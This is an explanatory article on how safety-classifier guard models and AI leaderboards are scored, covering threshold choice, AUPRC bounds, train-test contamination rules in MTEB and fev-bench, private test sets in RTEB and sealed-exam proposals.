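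A lenient rule still cannot make up for a missing category. OpenAI's service had no category for weapons. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, its AUPRC was 0.035 and Llama Guard's was 0.798, where random guessing would give about 0.02. The service's low score is therefore little evidence of how well it detects what its developers designed it to detect.

The ShieldGemma paper also uses the maximum rule for overall scores and one against all for single harms. One against all penalizes GPT-4, which labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment, because it counts each of those labels as an error. An operator who wants to block both harms would not mind them. The results were much closer on whether a prompt was harmful overall, with an AUPRC of 0.847 for GPT-4 and 0.883 to 0.894 for ShieldGemma.

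### Thresholds

A guard's F1 depends on the threshold at which it flags a text. Microsoft's Azure service rates each text's severity from 0 to 6 instead of giving a probability. Inan and colleagues tried every threshold from 1 to 6 and kept the one that scored best on the dataset. Choosing a threshold on test data favours the system it is chosen for, in this case the Azure baseline. Azure still reached an F1 of only 0.623 on Meta's prompts, compared with 0.872 for Llama Guard.

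Their appendix states that they set every threshold to 0.5, which presumably describes the systems that give probabilities. This was a poor threshold for OpenAI's service, which caught only 25% of the harmful prompts and had an F1 of 0.389. Its AUPRC of 0.764 shows that it could have done much better. If F is a classifier's best F1 at any threshold, its precision at each level of recall cannot exceed a certain value, and adding up those values gives:

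AUPRC ≤ F + (F² ÷ 2) × ln((2 − F) ÷ F)

For an AUPRC of 0.764, F, the best F1 at any threshold, must be at least 0.61. So the fixed threshold lowered the F1 of OpenAI's service by at least 22 points. Llama Guard also had the higher AUPRC, so its win does not depend on the threshold, but its lead in F1 is not a reliable measure of how much better it is.

The same calculation reveals a problem in ShieldGemma's main table, which reports each system's "optimal F1", the best it can reach at any threshold. Systems that give only yes-or-no answers have a single F1. For OpenAI's service on ToxicChat, the table lists an optimal F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588, but an AUPRC that high requires an optimal F1 of at least 0.46. The team took the baselines' scores from two earlier papers, and the 0.254 probably came from a fixed threshold. ShieldGemma's own scores used the best threshold, so the table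 exaggerates its lead over OpenAI's service.

WildGuard, which gives only yes-or-no answers, had an F1 of 0.708 on ToxicChat. The largest ShieldGemma model scored 0.729 at its best threshold, and the two smaller ones scored 0.704 and 0.694. The largest model might not have beaten WildGuard if its developers had been required to fix the threshold in advance.

The following example shows how such a reversal can happen. Two guards classify 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful.

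| Threshold | Guard A: caught, false alarms | Guard A: F1 | Guard B: caught, false alarms | Guard B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85, 25 | 0.81 | 82, 50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 60, 10 | 0.71 | 78, 24 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 35, 3 | 0.51 | 65, 12 | 0.73 |

If researchers choose the best threshold for each guard on the test data, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.77. If they fix both thresholds at 0.5 beforehand, B scores 0.77 and A scores 0.71. A is the better choice for an operator who has labelled data to tune the threshold, and B is better for one who will use the default. Researchers can compare the guards fairly for the first operator by choosing each threshold on separate validation data before testing.

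Some guards give no scores but still require a similar choice. Qwen3Guard labels texts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Researchers count "controversial" as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Strict mode catches more harmful texts but raises more false alarms, so the better mode depends on the test's policy. Chu and colleagues told their annotators to separate prompts that a guard should block from sensitive or controversial ones that the chatbot could handle. Strict mode is therefore likely to raise extra false alarms on their data. Anyone who reports only one mode should choose it before seeing the test results.

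### Prompts and tuning effort

Prompts can favour the system whose developers wrote them. For example, the ShieldGemma team tested GPT-4 with prompts the team had written, and a prompt that suits a guard model trained on its wording may not suit GPT-4. Researchers could try several prompts for each system on validation data, or use the prompt its developer recommends.

Trying more settings can also make a system better, even if nobody looks at the test data. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies between settings with a standard deviation of one point. If researchers could reliably identify the best setting, trying 30 for their own method and three for the baseline would give their method an average lead of 1.2 points. Their system would be more accurate, so the lead would persist on a new test set, but their method would be no better than the baseline.

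Papers often omit the information readers need to notice this. Dhar and colleagues review concerns about reporting, including hidden development budgets, and about comparing models, including unequal amounts of training data and differences in preprocessing. One remedy they describe is to plot performance against the development budget, so that a reader could compare the two methods after three attempts each, or after 30.

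## How should a leaderboard score systems that have seen some of its data?

Authors who find that their own system trained on a benchmark can leave it out, as Baszta's developers did with PL-Guard. This is harder for leaderboard maintainers, because new systems keep arriving and each may have trained on different parts of the data. If they accept only systems with no exposure, they may have few left to rank. They can instead mark the exposed systems, drop or replace the affected results, or test on data they keep secret.

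### MTEB's zero-shot score

The maintainers of MTEB, the benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, chose to mark exposed systems. Chung and colleagues ask developers to list their training datasets, then calculate a zero-shot score for each model:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on ÷ all benchmark datasets)

For example, the model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the English benchmark because it trained on the training splits of about 5% of the datasets. Chung and colleagues take its strong performance across the whole benchmark as a sign that it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

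At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% and models whose training data was unknown. This rewarded developers whose training data had some overlap for not reporting it. If two models had trained on the same 2 of 40 datasets and only one developer reported this, that developer's model would score 95% and be hidden, while the other would still be shown.

The maintainers had discussed this risk before they adopted the filter. *Zero shot* (x-tabdeveloping, 2025) proposed the code for it in January 2025, and a contributor, orionw, objected that showing models with unknown training data would encourage developers to keep it hidden. Kenneth Enevoldsen, a maintainer, worried that a stricter filter would leave most benchmarks nearly empty and that users would go to the unfiltered list or to another leaderboard. The team made the lenient version the default.

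Users then complained that the filter hid strong models whose developers had been honest. Chung and colleagues replaced it with an approach that keeps these models visible and informs users about their exposure. This removes the worst penalty for disclosure, but a developer may still prefer "unknown" to a low score.

### What the zero-shot score leaves out

The zero-shot score depends on developers' reports of which datasets they trained on. MTEB used to rely on developers for test results too, but it now keeps results in a central repository and requires a reference implementation of each model, so that others can rerun the test. Outsiders can't check these reports in the same way unless the developer releases the training data.

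The zero-shot score also counts datasets without measuring how much a model gained from them. A model that trained on 2 of a benchmark's 40 datasets would score 95% whether it gained 20 points on each, which would raise its average by one point, or two points on each, which would raise it by 0.1. MTEB can record whether a model trained on a dataset's training split or its test split, but the formula counts both the same way. A model that trained on datasets closely related to the benchmark's can still score 100%.

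Chung and colleagues plotted models' average results against their zero-shot scores on an older English version of MTEB. They conclude that the highest-ranked models rank there because they trained on benchmark tasks. This is plausible, but developers who use the benchmark's training splits may also use more or better training data overall, and the plot can't separate the two effects.

A developer of the embedding model Arctic Embed offered somewhat better evidence in the January 2025 discussion. Some rival models that did well on the retrieval benchmark MIRACL were much less competitive on CLEF, a little-known benchmark they had not trained on. The developer has a commercial interest in this finding, and the two benchmarks may differ in other ways, but a change in relative performance is harder to explain by difficulty alone.

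Readers should also check which way a source defines the score. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025), a post about a newer leaderboard from the MTEB team, defines it in a footnote as the share of the evaluation data that a model did train on. The footnote appears to be a mistake, because the post's main text treats a higher score as better.

### Replacing the result on a leaked task

The forecasting leaderboard *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) changes the results of models that have seen some of its data. It has 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 public datasets. A model may have trained on the past values that it will receive as input, or on the future values that it has to predict. Only the second kind of leakage directly inflates accuracy, but *fev-bench* counts both, because a model that has already seen a series is no longer forecasting it zero-shot.

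For every task, the developer of a pretrained model must report whether the model trained on any part of the dataset at the task's frequency. Versions at other frequencies do not count. This exemption is generous, since a model trained on hourly electricity use has trained on the numbers that add up to the daily totals.

If a developer reports that a model's training data overlaps with a task, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's result on that task with the result of a fixed reference model, Chronos-Bolt. When they released the benchmark, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest of the models that forecast one series at a time and had no reported overlap with any task.

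They considered dropping the leaked tasks instead, but found problems with both ways of doing so:

- If they drop a task only for the exposed model, each model's average covers a different set of tasks, and the averages are no longer comparable.
- If they drop it for everyone, the averages stay comparable, but every exposed submission permanently removes tasks from the benchmark. If ten new models each overlapped with a different random 5% of 100 tasks, only about 60 tasks would be left.

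### How the rule can decide the winner

Suppose a leaderboard scores two models, A and B, on four tasks, and higher scores are better. A trained on the data for task 1, and neither model trained on data for the other three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (exposed) | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| B | 30 | 65 | 63 | 64 |
| Reference model | 28 | – | – | – |

B beats A on all three clean tasks, but the overall winner depends on what the leaderboard does about task 1.

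| Treatment of task 1 | A's average | B's average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every result | 59 | 55.5 | A |
| Drop it for A only | 62 | 55.5 | A |
| Drop it for both | 62 | 64 | B |
| Replace A's result with the reference's | 53.5 | 55.5 | B |

Dropping task 1 for A alone makes the comparison worse. Task 1 is the hardest, so A's average rises by three points without it, while B's stays the same.

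Replacement gives a sensible answer here, but it does not estimate what A would have scored on task 1 without exposure. If that score were 40, A's fair average would be 56.5 and A should win. The break-even score is 36. The leaderboard doesn't show whether A's true score is above or below 36, so replacement treats A as only as good as the reference.

The choice matters just as much for guard models. GuardReasoner-VL trained on the training splits of three of the six benchmarks in the earlier comparison with Llama Guard 3. Its average F1 across all six is 87.2, compared with 79.8 for Llama Guard 3. On the three it did not train on, Llama Guard 3 leads 92.7 to 89.4. If a leaderboard used Llama Guard 3 as the reference, GuardReasoner-VL would score 78.2 over all six and lose narrowly.

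A guard leaderboard would therefore need a reference whose training data is known to be clean, and few guards qualify. The replacement rule would also discard some real information, since GuardReasoner-VL may be good at the kind of text in ToxicChat and would get no credit for it.

### How much replacement costs in practice

Shchur and colleagues measure accuracy with a skill score, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a simple forecast that repeats the last season. The score uses a geometric mean over the tasks so that no single task dominates. The table shows some of their results for forecasts that give a range of possible values.

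| Model | Tasks with replaced results | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0 | 47.3 |
| TiRex | 1 | 42.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10 | 42.2 |
| Toto-1.0 | 8 | 40.8 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 28 | 39.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt (reference) | 0 | 38.9 |

A developer loses little by admitting a small overlap if the leaderboard replaces only the affected scores. If Chronos-2 had trained on the data for ten typical tasks, its skill score would fall from 47.3 to about 46.5, and it would still be well ahead. MTEB's first filter, by contrast, hid a model for a single overlap.

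A model's score measures its own performance less well as more of its results are replaced. More than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's results are Chronos-Bolt's, which brings their scores closer together. On the 72 tasks that Moirai-2.0 forecast itself, the published scores imply that its errors were about 1% lower than Chronos-Bolt's.

To check whether their rule affected the ranking, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which at least one other model had an overlap. The order of the remaining models did not change. This is good evidence that replacing and dropping produce similar rankings on this leaderboard, but it does not show the effect of overlaps that developers did not report.

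The rule also lets the developer of a model that is worse than Chronos-Bolt raise the model's score by reporting overlaps that do not exist. A useless model with 100 reported overlaps would get exactly Chronos-Bolt's score. Readers would notice that many, because the leaderboard shows the share of leaked tasks, but a few false reports would be less obvious. The maintainers could prevent this by using the worse of the model's own result and Chronos-Bolt's for each reported overlap.

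There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Shchur and Ansari helped develop both the original Chronos and Chronos-2, the top-ranked model. Their claims of zero overlap may well be right, but they are self-reported, like everyone else's.

Shchur and colleagues argue that a public benchmark has no practical alternative to self-reporting, because automatic detection would require membership inference, which is unreliable for text and even harder for numbers. They mention two other options, withholding the test data or collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. The second rules out exposure to the answers, but developers may wait months for a result.

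### Private test sets

RTEB, which tests how well embedding models find relevant documents, launched in October 2025 with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones. Only MTEB's maintainers could access the private data. They published a description and a few samples of each private dataset, and promised not to release models trained on the data.

Hugging Face suggests that a large drop from a model's public score to its private score is a sign of overfitting. This check works only if the public and private data are about equally hard. Octen, a developer of embedding models, has published both scores for 18 models, and all 18 did better on the private data. The scores below measure how well a model ranks the ten documents it considers most relevant, and 1 is perfect.

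| Model | Public | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.7953 | 0.8157 | +0.0204 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.7434 | 0.8277 | +0.0843 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.7310 | 0.7838 | +0.0528 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.7218 | 0.8075 | +0.0857 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.5090 | 0.7091 | +0.2001 |

Octen presents its model's similar scores on the public and private datasets as proof that the model has not overfitted. But every other developer's models gained more on the private data, so Octen's small gain could equally mean that its model is unusually well adapted to the public datasets. Octen generated training data for all of RTEB's subject areas and languages, which fits that explanation. Models with high public scores also tend to gain less because they have less room to improve, so the figures do not establish whether Octen's model has overfitted.

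The private data can still reveal differences that the public data hides. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, the researcher stephantul compared small models trained by two methods. The two multilingual models scored 24.5 and 23.2 out of 100 on the public datasets, a gap of 1.3 points, but they were 7.1 points apart on the private ones. stephantul had expected the other model to win.

Keeping test data private does not guarantee that its contents are new. One of RTEB's private finance datasets is a reworked version of TAT-QA, a public collection of questions and answers, and another combines two public datasets with about 1,300 new pairs. The private legal data includes French court rulings and Japanese laws from public websites. A model may have trained on these public texts even if nobody leaked the private files.

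### Who holds the private data

Octen's main complaint was that some participants in RTEB could access the private datasets and others could not. Even careful participants with access could learn what kind of training data would help. The maintainers promised not to release a model trained on the private data, but they did not explicitly rule out using that data to choose between models or training methods.

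Octen points to models whose advantage is concentrated in the private datasets, but this is weak evidence of unfair access. voyage-3-large has the highest private score in Octen's table, but its gain over its public score is about the same as Gemini's and smaller than most other models'. A model could also do relatively well on the private data because its rivals had overfitted to the public data, which the private data was meant to detect.

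The structural problem exists whether or not anyone exploited it, and according to Octen, core members of the MTEB team acknowledged it. MTEB's maintainers then changed the leaderboard's code to hide the private scores and leave them out of the ranking. They called the change temporary, but MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still carried the notice at the end of November 2026. The ranking therefore depends on public datasets again, including HumanEval, which Baidu's ERNIE could reproduce almost in full.

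Ideally, an organisation that runs a private test would have no system in the ranking. If that is impossible, several organisations could each contribute a dataset, and the leaderboard could leave out a contributor's own dataset when scoring its systems. When comparing those systems with the baselines, the leaderboard would have to leave the same dataset out of the baselines' averages too, so that the averages are comparable.

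### What a provider sees during a test

Maintainers can run a model with public weights on their own computers, so its developer learns nothing about the test items. To test a commercial service, they have to send the items to its provider. The provider of an embedding model receives the queries and documents, but not the labels showing which documents answer which query.

An input leak, in which a company sees the test texts but not the answers, may be enough to compromise a later test. The company could train on the texts or ask another model to work out the missing answers. A contract can forbid this, but the maintainers would have trouble checking compliance. With a guard benchmark like Gadzi Język, the prompts alone would reveal the labels.

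When a private test is reused, it remains new to every model that the maintainers run themselves, but the next version of a commercial service may have been trained on items sent to an earlier version. Maintainers can reduce this risk by sending each item to a service only once, or by mixing the test items with many similar texts that they do not score.

### What outsiders lose

Private test data also prevents outsiders from learning why a system failed. When Enevoldsen ran stephantul's four models on RTEB, stephantul received the scores but could not inspect individual mistakes, and had little to report beyond them. Shchur and colleagues make the same objection to withheld data in forecasting, where researchers need to see the series on which a model does badly.

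Outsiders cannot check the labels either. For one private dataset of German court decisions, RTEB's maintainers used BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, to help decide which documents were relevant. They admit that this introduces some bias. It could favour models that rely on shared words over those that recognise shared meaning, but only the maintainers can measure how much.

Keeping the dataset private would have a serious drawback for guards, because their scores depend so much on how harm is defined. Researchers could read ToxicChat's prompts, which is how they discovered that its labels often conflict with other policies. Without that access, a guard's developers might not be able to tell whether a low score reflected dangerous mistakes or a reasonable disagreement about swearing. Maintainers could release a random tenth of the items after each round and replace them with new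 ones, which would allow some error analysis without exposing the whole test.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose keeping the test secret only until it is over. They take the idea from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and their procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input format, computing limits and method of scoring.
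2. A small committee collects tasks through an open call. It keeps both the tasks and their types secret, and contributors of tasks normally may not enter a model.
3. The organisers encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the file. This is a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file.
4. Developers submit a final version of their model before the organisers reveal any tasks.
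5. The organisers run every submission with the same software and settings.
6. They publish the scores, followed by the tasks and the scoring code.

Step 4 is meant to stop developers from testing many versions and publishing the best result. Cruz and Aji cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, in which one provider tested up to 27 private versions before releasing a model. In a sealed exam, a team could still try many versions on its own data, but it would have to choose one before seeing an exam score.

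Step 6 restores most of what private test sets take away. Outsiders can examine individual errors, dispute labels and rerun models with public weights. Developers can search their training data to check whether the tasks were new to their systems. The provider's early access to the tasks also matters less, since everyone will see them soon afterwards.

A company could still change the system behind its commercial service during the exam, or pass difficult questions to another system. Cruz and Aji propose making companies commit to a version and repeating some questions to detect changes. They accept that neither measure can rule out hidden help, so they want separate rankings for services and for models that the organisers run themselves.

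The main drawback is that each exam can be used only once, so the organisers need new tasks every time. A small set of tasks can also favour some systems by chance. New tasks may resemble old material, so sealing them does not rule out contamination. Cruz and Aji have not tried the procedure, and they present it as an occasional addition to ordinary benchmarks.

To adapt a sealed exam for guards, the organisers should publish their definition of harm in advance, even if they keep the types of attack secret. Otherwise the exam would partly test whether developers had guessed that definition.

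### What developers disclose

Marking, dropping and replacing results all depend on developers' willingness to report overlap. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 developers and found that only nine gave the public adequate information. Four had released their training data under open licences, and the other five had published overlap figures and explained how they calculated them. The paper argues that developers should do one or the other whenever they report results on a public test.

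The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less systematic, but how much developers disclose about their training data seems to differ a lot between fields. Disclosure is best in forecasting, where Shchur and colleagues say that every pretrained model with public weights already comes with the information they need. Developers of embedding models vary more. Some reported training on the training splits of nearly half of MTEB's datasets, while others did not report their training data.

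Some developers of language models now publish detailed searches for leaks, as in the *K2-Horizon* and *IronLLM* reports, though their rules for what counts as a match differ. In other cases, such as ERNIE, outsiders have had to do the search. Among guard developers, the Baszta and HiveTraceGuard-Pro teams are unusually open.

In the MTEB discussion, orionw suggested that companies that want to keep their training data secret could certify which benchmarks they had not trained on. Enevoldsen agreed that this would be easier for them than listing everything they had used. Outsiders could not verify such a statement directly, but a reproduction test might expose a false one, which would give companies some reason to be careful.

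A list of the individual test items that a search found in the training data would be even more useful. It would reveal little about the rest of that data, and a leaderboard could then score every system on the items that no developer had flagged.
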